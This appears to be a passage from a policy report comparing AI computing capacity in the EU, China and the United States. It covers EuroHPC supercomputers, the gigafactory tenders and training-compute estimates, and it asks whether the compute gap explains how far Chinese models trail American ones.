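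| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 2023 | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | 4,500 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 2022 | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | 4,400 |
| LUMI | Finland | 2022 | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 2,300 |
| Daedalus | Greece | 2026 | about 2,000 Nvidia GH200 | 2,000 |
| Arrhenius | Sweden | 2026 | 1,528 Nvidia GH200 | 1,500 |
| Five smaller machines | Various | 2021 onwards | about 1,800, mostly Nvidia A100 | 600 |
| Total | | | about 59,000 | about 39,000 |

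The GH200 combines an AI chip of the H100's generation with an ordinary processor, so each counts as one H100e. The number for Daedalus is an estimate. EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026) lists a LINPACK score for Daedalus 28% higher than that of Arrhenius, which uses the same type of chip.

LUMI has more than twice as many AI chips as MareNostrum 5 but half as many H100e, because AMD's MI250X is no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Measured at 16-bit precision, LUMI would count as about 4,600 H100e.

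EuroHPC JU advertises "up to 10 exaflops" of 16-bit performance for the Leonardo supercomputer, which would equal about 10,000 H100e. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) shows the EU's known total rising by only 4.3 exaflops in November 2022, when Leonardo appears to have been added to the data. The advertised figure is probably higher because it includes the extra speed the chips gain when they can skip zeros in a calculation.

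JUPITER provides about 60% of the EuroHPC machines' total computing power. It uses around 15 megawatts, according to EuroCC's *JUPITER* (2025), while the computers at Colossus 2 need more than 1,200 megawatts. Together, the EuroHPC machines have less than 3% of Colossus 2's computing power.

JUPITER's core funding was €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the German government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. According to an article quoted by Lockwood, the hardware, software and services cost €273 million, or about $13,400 per chip. This per-chip price is about half what Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's customers paid for an H100 or H200 in 2024, so the EU seems to have got good value. AI developers share JUPITER with other users, including climate scientists and brain researchers, so they can't expect to have the whole machine for months.

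### AI Factories

EuroHPC is also setting up 19 AI Factories, public centres that give small companies, startups and researchers computing time and technical help. The investment totals €2.6 billion across 16 countries, according to slides from EuroHPC JU. Some centres use existing supercomputers while they wait for new ones.

By the end of August 2026, EuroHPC had signed six contracts for new AI Factory machines. It signed the contract for the HammerHAI machine in Stuttgart in March, and BeBeez reported that the machine should start operating in the second half of 2026. Contracts for machines in Linköping, Sweden, and in Luxembourg followed in April and July. The sixth machine, LUMI-AI, has a budget of €387.8 million and should open in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

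LUMI-AI should have ten times the AI capacity of LUMI. That would be 23,000 H100e at 8-bit precision or 46,000 at 16-bit. If the whole €2.6 billion were spent on computing power at LUMI-AI's price per H100e, the AI Factories would have between 150,000 and 310,000 H100e. The programme is often described as 19 sites with "up to 25,000" H100e each, which would total 475,000, well above this estimate.

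Announcements in exaflops can make the new machines look larger than they are. IT-Online reports that an expansion of MareNostrum 5 will provide about 20 exaflops for AI training, without giving the precision. At the H100's 8-bit speed, that equals about 10,000 H100e. But the same article lists Blue Swan, a Bavarian system with 1,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, at 11 exaflops, more than twice the chips' normal 8-bit speed. If both figures use the same method, the Spanish expansion would have about 1,800 chips, or 4,500 H100e.

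France will also get a large public supercomputer, Alice Recoque. The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany’s Exascale “Jupiter” Supercomputer* gives Alice Recoque's budget as €542 million, including the building, power and cooling.

### European companies and American clouds

The French developer Mistral is the EU's best-known owner of AI chips outside the public sector. In June 2025 Mistral and Nvidia announced that the first phase of Mistral's cloud service would have 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100e each, these would provide 45,000 H100e, slightly more than all the EuroHPC machines in the table combined, but the announcement does not show how many of the chips are running.

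Other European owners include telephone companies and "neoclouds", which specialise in renting out AI chips. Their total is hard to estimate because Epoch AI has separate ownership figures for the largest American companies and for China, but not for European companies. Some of their chips are also outside the EU. Nebius, for example, is based in Amsterdam but runs a large site in New Jersey.

American cloud companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have in each of their European regions. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a European Commission assessment that Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease new colocation capacity in the EU. In a colocation centre, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings the computers, so a European company can own a data centre while an American one owns every chip in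 it.

Europe 2031's list of AI data centres is indirect evidence of how much American capacity is missing from public lists. It covers sites of at least 10 megawatts, including those in Britain and Norway, whose combined capacity should reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The project estimates that world capacity was about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year and is growing 2.2-fold a year, which would bring it to 66 gigawatts by the end. The European sites would then have only 3% of the total, although the customs data indicate 5.1% for the EU alone.

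The list leaves out general cloud data centres, so the missing chips could be in American cloud regions. Europe 2031 expects those data centres to hold little AI capacity, but the customs data suggest they could hold a lot. The growth rate could also be too high for 2026.

European governments can inspect an American-owned site on their territory, but they have less control over who uses its chips than they do with JUPITER. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue similarly in *AI supply chain country report* that, across the AI industry, neither a company's headquarters nor its production sites are enough to give a government control.

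### The gigafactory plan

In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed five gigafactories for training and running frontier models, each with at least 100,000 H100e. In July 2026 EuroHPC opened bidding for a larger plan. The plan covers up to four sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips and up to three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

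If EuroHPC chooses all seven gigafactories, they will have at least 600,000 chips. That many chips would provide 600,000 H100e if they were H100s, or 1.5 million if they were Nvidia B300s. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that the sites would more than double the EU's AI computing power. That would require chips about as fast as B300s. A site with 100,000 B300s would have 250,000 H100e, about a sixth of what Colossus 2 already has. If the site used as much power per chip as Colossus 2, its computers would need about 210 megawatts, 14 times as much as JUPITER.

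The headline cost is €30 billion, but most of that money is not yet committed:

| Source | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, first phase | €1 billion | Committed |
| Participating states, first phase | At least €1 billion | Must at least match the EU's share |
| EU, second phase | €4 billion | Depends on the EU budget after 2027 |
| Participating states, second phase | About €4 billion | Implied by the €10 billion public total |
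| Private investors | €20 billion | Expected |

Private companies have to pay for construction. The EU and the participating states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, which should help the owners raise money. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them. If each side pays 17%, together they will cover about a third of that cost.

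The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* lists 18 EU countries that have joined the purchasing agreement. They include France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland, but not the Netherlands, Belgium or Austria.

On 5 November EuroHPC extended the 12 November deadline of its call for AI gigafactory consortia. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Before the extension, european.cloud (2026) expected decisions in early 2027. One group of bidders consists of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Skeleton and the British company Nscale, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

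The Commission wants the sites to operate by mid-2028, according to Andrei Stan's *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (2026), which would be little more than a year after the decisions. OpenAI's site in Abilene had its first computers running after 13 months, so a bidder with land and a power connection could meet the target for its first buildings. A typical German project would take 42 months, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate, and would miss the target by years.

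### Who would use the gigafactories

*Built for Purpose?* (Sieker 2025), a paper for the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, argues that the Commission has paid too much attention to the supply of computing power and too little to demand. A large cluster loses money when its chips are idle. American owners often avoid this by signing an anchor customer, such as OpenAI, that agrees to use much or all of a site.

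Sieker argues that only leading AI developers need as much computing power as a gigafactory would provide, and the EU has just one such developer, Mistral. Of the 36 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by October 2025, American developers trained 28 and Mistral two. The first phase of Mistral's own cluster would take up less than a fifth of the capacity of a gigafactory with 100,000 B300s.

Sieker recommends that gigafactories without an anchor customer serve many companies, startups and universities instead, and offer them software and technical support that ordinary cloud companies do not provide. But this would weaken the case for such large sites, because hundreds of smaller jobs could run just as well on several smaller clusters.

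The Commission justifies the gigafactories partly on security grounds. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), which announces the bidding, cites resilience and strategic autonomy. In *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (2026), Ceccarelli, a Commission official, warns that foreign export controls or price rises could hurt the EU because nearly all its AI chips come from a few foreign suppliers. The gigafactories would not remove that risk, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. They could still make the EU less dependent on American cloud companies.

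The Commission plans to address the demand problem by making public authorities an anchor customer. They would cover part of the cost while European demand grows, and bidders must show evidence of other customers. This makes the plan less risky than Sieker's 2025 paper suggested, but owners must still find buyers for most of the capacity.

Some of those buyers could be American. The rules allow hyperscalers to act as anchor customers, and the services they run at a gigafactory may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that the EU could come to rely on the companies whose dominance it wants to reduce. *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter from the European AI Forum on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the gigafactories but asks that the selection process protect sovereignty. If Microsoft rented half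 of a European-owned gigafactory, all the site's chips would count as European by location and owner, but half would count as American by user.

### Why the EU's share fell

The EU was in a much stronger position in 2022, when LUMI and Leonardo opened. Both stayed among the world's ten fastest supercomputers for three years (EuroHPC JU, 2025). In November 2022, known clusters located in the EU had 22% as much 16-bit computing power as those in the United States, according to Federal Reserve figures. LUMI and Leonardo provided just over half of the EU's total.

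By July 2025 the EU had 6% as much AI computing power as the United States. The EU total had grown fivefold, with JUPITER providing about a third of the increase, but the American total had grown about 17-fold after correcting for the apparent double counting of Colossus. The EU's true decline relative to the United States was probably smaller, because lists of known clusters over-represent public machines and so overstate the EU's position in 2022.

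Trade data show a similar change. The EU imported 43% as much AI-related hardware by value as the United States in the first seven months of 2023, and 20% as much in the same months of 2025. EU imports rose by 56%, while American imports more than tripled. These figures include ordinary servers and computer parts, so they are better evidence of the trend than of the EU's share of AI chips.

The lack of a European hyperscaler is the best-supported explanation. Companies built most of the world's new capacity after 2022, and Sieker cites an estimate that American and Chinese companies operate 95% of commercially available AI computing power. European governments kept building supercomputers, but slowly. EuroHPC chose Finland to host LUMI-AI in December 2024 and signed the contract 20 months later, whereas the owner of Colossus installed its first 100,000 chips in 122 days.

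Private investment was also much smaller than in the United States. The gigafactory plan's €30 billion, spread over several years, is about 5% of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026 alone. This is partly because the EU has no hyperscaler, while American companies can pay for data centres with profits from their existing businesses.

Electricity prices are a more disputed cause of the EU's gap with the United States. Europe 2031 finds that most of Europe's AI capacity is in the Nordic countries, where hydropower is plentiful, so energy seems to affect where companies build within Europe. But in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the electricity price reduces an American site's value by only about 4%, so high prices alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

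Grid delays are worse in some EU countries than in others. Germany is slow, but the same model ranks Finland among the faster countries. Europe 2031 says it is unclear whether companies could get power sooner in Europe than in other Western regions. Delays probably held back construction in countries such as Germany, but they can't explain why companies did not build more in the faster ones.

Sieker adds two other causes, a shortage of AI researchers and stricter rules on training data. In 2022, 57% of top AI researchers worked in the United States and 16% in Britain, France and Germany combined. Britain is outside the EU, so the share for France and Germany alone was smaller. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

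### The EU's fleet by location and owner

The table divides the EU's hosted computing power by owner. Richardson and colleagues estimate that American companies accounted for 56% of AI data-centre investment outside the United States, and the American figure assumes that they own the same share of computing power in the EU. The upper end of the American range adds the quarter of investment for which the researchers could not identify an operator. All the ranges for company-owned chips also allow for an error of 2 percentage points in the EU's 5.1% share of the world total.

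| Part of the fleet | Basis | H100e (8-bit), 2026 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips in the EU | Location | 1.4 million | 0.8 to 1.9 million |
| EuroHPC machines | Location and owner | 39,000 | 35,000 to 45,000 |
| American companies' chips in the EU | Location and owner | 0.8 million | 0.5 to 1.6 million |
| All other owners' chips in the EU | Location and owner | 0.6 million | 0.1 to 0.8 million |
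| EU companies' chips outside the EU | Owner | No estimate | n/a |

The row for other owners covers European companies, national public machines outside EuroHPC and companies from countries such as Britain. We calculated it by subtracting the EuroHPC and American figures from the total, so it would shrink if American companies owned more than 56%. The division between American and other owners is much less certain than the EuroHPC total because the investment data end in 2024 and include planned sites.

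## From fleet size to who can train a frontier model

In mid-2026, according to the customs data, the EU hosted about 1.4 million H100e, China 2.7 million and the United States 20 million. Even the EU's fleet, if used in full for 100 days, could do nearly ten times as much arithmetic as went into xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate. But nobody controls a whole national fleet, and most of its chips are busy with other work, so who can train a frontier model depends on how much of a fleet one developer can get, and for how long.

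### The training formula

The amount of arithmetic a cluster can put into one model is:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

For 100,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) with 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, this gives:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The table applies the formula to three real sites, assuming that every chip works on one model for 100 days. For Horinger, it uses Cottier and Bye's chip counts and the 16-bit speeds that Blablová and Rahman collected, 752 trillion FLOP/s for the Ascend 910C and 376 trillion for the 910B.

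| System | Peak speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | FLOP at 40% utilisation | At 30% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 100,000 H100s | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Horinger, November 2026 | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| JUPITER, the EU's largest public machine | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |

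At equal utilisation, Colossus 2 could do about 18 times as much training as Horinger. The number of chips at Horinger is uncertain, so its estimated training compute at 40% utilisation ranges from 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP across the 90% interval.

Ascend chips probably reach a smaller share of their peak speed than Nvidia chips do. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, assumes 30%, the figure Huawei reported for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 Ascends. That figure applies only while a run is making progress. Cunningham also assumes that failures, restarts and communication delays take up 25 to 60% of the time, which lowers utilisation to 12 to 23%. At that rate, Horinger would perform between 8.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Nvidia clusters also lose time to failures, so 40% utilisation is optimistic for a long run on any chip.

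Cunningham's model implies a larger gap in training than in rated speed. In it, one Nvidia GB300, the version of the B300 for large racks, does 8 to 10 times as much training as a 910C. Colossus 2 has about five times as many chips as Horinger, so on that basis it would have 40 to 50 times the training capacity.

Lower numerical precision can widen the gap further. DeepSeek trains its models partly with 8-bit numbers, which could double the output of the 100,000 H100s to 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same utilisation. According to Cunningham, the 910C does not support the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses, though the newer Ascend 950 does.

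### Known training runs by country

The next table lists some of the largest training runs with public estimates. Most figures come from Epoch AI, but those for Kimi K3 and LongCat-2.0 come from Cunningham. The table gives the developer's country, regardless of where the chips were. The last column gives scores as of December 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale.

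| Model | Developer | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | July 2026 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | n/a |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
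| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | China | June 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | n/a |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |

The score for DeepSeek-V3 belongs to an updated version from March 2025.

Grok 4 used about 20 times as much compute as Kimi K3, the largest Chinese run in the table. The American estimates are the weaker ones. Epoch AI labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative" and has none at all for Anthropic's and Google's best models of late 2025. Many Chinese developers publish the size of their models and how much text they trained on, which is enough for a rough estimate:

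training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot has not published how many tokens it trained the model on, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion, roughly what Meituan reported for LongCat-2.0. The rule then gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than Cunningham's own figure. If Moonshot used twice as many tokens, the estimate would double.

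Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating from past growth, Epoch AI expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. None of the Chinese models in the table comes close to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute estimates in Epoch AI's database by country. As of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. The total excludes models without an estimate, which probably understates the American share because the leading American companies disclose the least.

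The largest training runs of 2026 have probably used more compute than Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a record run in December 2026 would use roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take Colossus 2 about 100 days. At 30% utilisation, Horinger would need more than six years to do the same. This extrapolation is uncertain, because GPT-5 was the best model of its day with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

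The largest known Chinese training runs used much less computing than China's largest sites could supply. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, Horinger could do nearly nine times the arithmetic used to train Kimi K3. Europe's JUPITER could in principle exceed the estimated training compute of GPT-5 in the same time at 40% utilisation. The size of the largest cluster therefore does not explain why Chinese and European training runs have been so much smaller than Grok 4's.

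### From a national fleet to one developer

A better explanation is that each developer gets only a small part of its country's fleet and uses only a small part of that for its largest run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
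|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 28% of the world total. OpenAI alone used almost as much as the roughly 1.9 million H100e that all Chinese companies owned at that date, including the median estimate for smuggled chips. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years.

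In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and half for research and training. Final training runs use only part of the research and training half, because developers test new methods on smaller models first. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who says developers want to be sure of their methods before they commit to a long and expensive run. Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of a model's total compute.

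Given these proportions, a final training run may use only a small share of a country's total compute. The comparison below assumes that ten Chinese developers equally share all the compute China used at the end of 2025, which was about 2.1 million H100e, including smuggled chips and a low estimate for rented ones.

| | OpenAI | One of ten Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| All compute used (H100e) | 1,743,000 | 210,000 |
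| Research and training, at one half | 870,000 | 105,000 |
| Final runs, at a fifth of that | 174,000 | 21,000 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| One year of final runs (16-bit FLOP) | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |

By this calculation, OpenAI's capacity for final runs is 11 times that of a Chinese developer with an equal share, although the United States hosted only about 7 times as much compute as China used. Actual shares in China are unequal, so the leading developer there is probably closer to OpenAI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts a leading American developer's compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. If that ratio applied to OpenAI, the Chinese developer would have about 500,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of the compute China used.

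China's compute is spread over many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier developers with dozens of capable Chinese ones and considers China's larger number a strength. But having so many developers is a handicap for training large models, because each has fewer chips. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the Ascends Huawei planned to make in 2025 could do 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at full speed, 20 times the compute used for Grok 4. But they doubt that this is enough for a leading model, since dozens of developers would divide the chips and use many of them to answer requests.

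American developers also share sites. Epoch AI lists four users of Colossus 2, so none of them can count on having the whole site for 100 days.

### Training across several sites

A developer without one large cluster can try to spread a training run over several smaller ones, but moving data between them is difficult. Each training step produces an adjustment for every weight, so a model with a trillion weights produces 2 terabytes of adjustments per step at two bytes each. A connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would need 20 seconds to send them, which could easily be longer than the calculations take. Developers can send less data by letting each cluster take many steps alone before averaging the results, but the model may then learn less from each step.

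In the Chinese tests that CAICT describes, runs spread over several sites kept 95 to 98% of the performance of a single cluster. If a frontier run could do as well, ten sites the size of Horinger would deliver about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, roughly half as much as Colossus 2. They would take up 30% of China's compute, so the developer would still have to persuade other users to give up their chips.

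Other stages of development are much easier to spread across several sites. After the initial training on text, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing time goes into generating the attempts, which separate copies of the model can do at different sites. Many experiments can also be spread across sites.

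Different makes of chip can also share this work, although Cunningham thinks they cannot simply be combined for one tightly connected run. Among China's smaller designers, Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025, and Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year. A developer could use these for experiments and keep its Ascend or Nvidia clusters for the main run. Training across sites therefore eases the limits on development as a whole more than the limit on the largest single run.

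### Chinese models trained on Chinese chips

The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, the most impressive run reported on domestic hardware so far. The model uses about 48 billion weights per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meituan did not name the chip, but Cunningham narrows it down from the company's remark that each had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950. The 910B fits, with 64 gigabytes, as would a similar chip from another Chinese designer. The training formula shows that the claim is plausible for 910Bs at 30% utilisation, if the run makes progress 60% of the time:

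50,000 × 376 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 0.6 × 33 days ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meituan says no failure forced it to return to an earlier version of the model. That would be a clear improvement on DeepSeek's experience with R2, which it could not train on Ascend chips. But Meituan did not publish the chip utilisation, the failure rate or the length of the run, so the run's efficiency is unknown.

LongCat-2.0 used about half as much compute as GPT-4, which came out more than three years earlier. According to Cunningham, independent tests place LongCat-2.0 near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models. The run shows that Chinese chips can train a large model from start to finish, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take 50 times as much compute.

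DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is harder to interpret. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training of its V4 model, released in April 2026, but did not say which stage. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham finds that this is enough to serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs.

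The Ascend 950DT should make domestic training easier. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of them could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. The same number of GB300s would take about five days. The whole project, including experiments, would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year. That is between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so China could support only a few such projects at once.

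### What European developers train on

European developers rely on Nvidia chips. Mistral said it trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s. At 40% utilisation, 100 days on that many chips would give about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as LongCat-2.0. Many cloud companies, inside or outside the EU, could rent out 3,000 chips, so a run of this size is weak evidence of Europe's own computing capacity.

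The 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips that Mistral announced for its own cloud service could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, if all of them were running and none were serving customers. That is nearly a third of Grok 4's training compute. Mistral could train a much larger model than any Chinese one in the table without using a public supercomputer, but it would have to turn away customers.

### How far Chinese models trail

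Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Chinese models reached the same scores seven months later on average. Other tests give lags of a similar size:

| Test | Models compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Chinese and American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| American government tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
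| ECI | Open-weight and closed | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| British government hacking tests | Open-weight and closed | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The American tests come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, and the third row comes from Epoch AI. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now Chinese, so the open-weight lag is a reasonable guide to China's lag.

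In December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, released in October, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June. That is a lag of four months. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Kimi K3's standing against American models depends heavily on the test. One day after its release, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it was third on a widely used index, behind two American models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that a week later it scored 32.2% on a joint British and American evaluation of hacking ability, where the top American models averaged 76.2%. One of the evaluation's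 tests measures whether a model can build a working attack from a software flaw it is given (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot may have done less training for this kind of task.

A gap between models that sounds negligible as a percentage can represent months of progress. For the gap between the top American and Chinese models, Caixin Global (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. The average gap between open-weight and closed models on the ECI is 8 points, only about 5% of the leading scores, but it takes four months to close.

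### Does the compute gap explain the lag?

One view is that Chinese models trail because their developers have less compute. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months and the compute advantage at about seven to one. Wang adds that American developers earn more and use the money to attract researchers, many of them Chinese, who also come for the computing power. If compute determines how far Chinese models trail, the lag should grow when China's share of the world's compute falls.

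The opposing view is that Chinese developers can make up for much of the shortage. They publish and read open research, design models that need less computation, and have rented chips abroad. They also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If these methods work well enough, the lag should stay the same or shrink even when the compute gap grows.

The lag has not grown with the compute gap. Leaving out smuggled and rented chips, Chinese companies' share of the world's compute fell during 2024 and 2025, and most new capacity went to the United States in early 2026. Over roughly the same period, AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against a simple link between national compute and capability. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled in 2025, and Chinese companies may also have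 rented more chips, so the compute they could use may have fallen behind less than their share of legally owned chips suggests.

The sizes of individual training runs also support the view that methods matter. Grok 3 used about 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, but their ECI scores were within about 2 points. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with far less compute. But final runs are an incomplete measure, because better methods come partly from experiments, which also need compute.

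A simple calculation suggests how the two views fit together. Suppose a model's capability depends on "effective compute", meaning the amount of arithmetic multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A developer with less compute then trails by:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

The world's stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year. If better methods also tripled the value of each FLOP every year, effective compute would grow about 10-fold. The tripling is only an assumption, but it shows how much the result depends on shared methods:

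| American advantage in compute | Lag if only compute improves | Lag if both sides also share better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 (national totals) | 20 months | 10 months |
| 3.5 to 1 (leading developers, Parrack's figure) | 13 months | 7 months |

The compute gap is large enough to explain the whole lag, and in three of the four cases the model predicts a longer lag than the tests show. The predicted lag falls to the observed four to eight months only if Chinese developers have quick access to the best methods and a large share of China's compute. On this reading, the compute gap causes a lag that the rapid spread of methods keeps short. The model leaves out differences in talent, data and money, which could also cause a lag. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

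Nobody knows how much of the spread comes from distillation. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress, pointing to original methods in Chinese papers that American researchers recognise as real advances. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) treats distillation as one of several American contributions, along with smuggled chips and training tasks bought from American suppliers. The post singles out distillation because it may have a large effect and be relatively easy to prevent.

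Restrictions could soon provide a better test. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation. A longer lag soon after the crackdown, while China's compute kept rising, would suggest that distillation had been important. But the November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad arrived at about the same time, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

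The strongest predictions on both sides have done badly. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145 on the ECI, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. American models still led the index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Yet the American compute advantage of at least five to one has not produced a lead of more than 14 months at any time since 2023. RAND also argued that the United States could run far more copies of its models even if Chinese models became equally good, and that argument has held up better.

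### If AI speeds up AI research

The dispute matters more if AI systems take over improving AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Research would then depend less on the number of human experts and more on how many AI systems a company could run as researchers and how many experiments they could do. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that helps write code to models that build their successors without human help, which is not yet possible.

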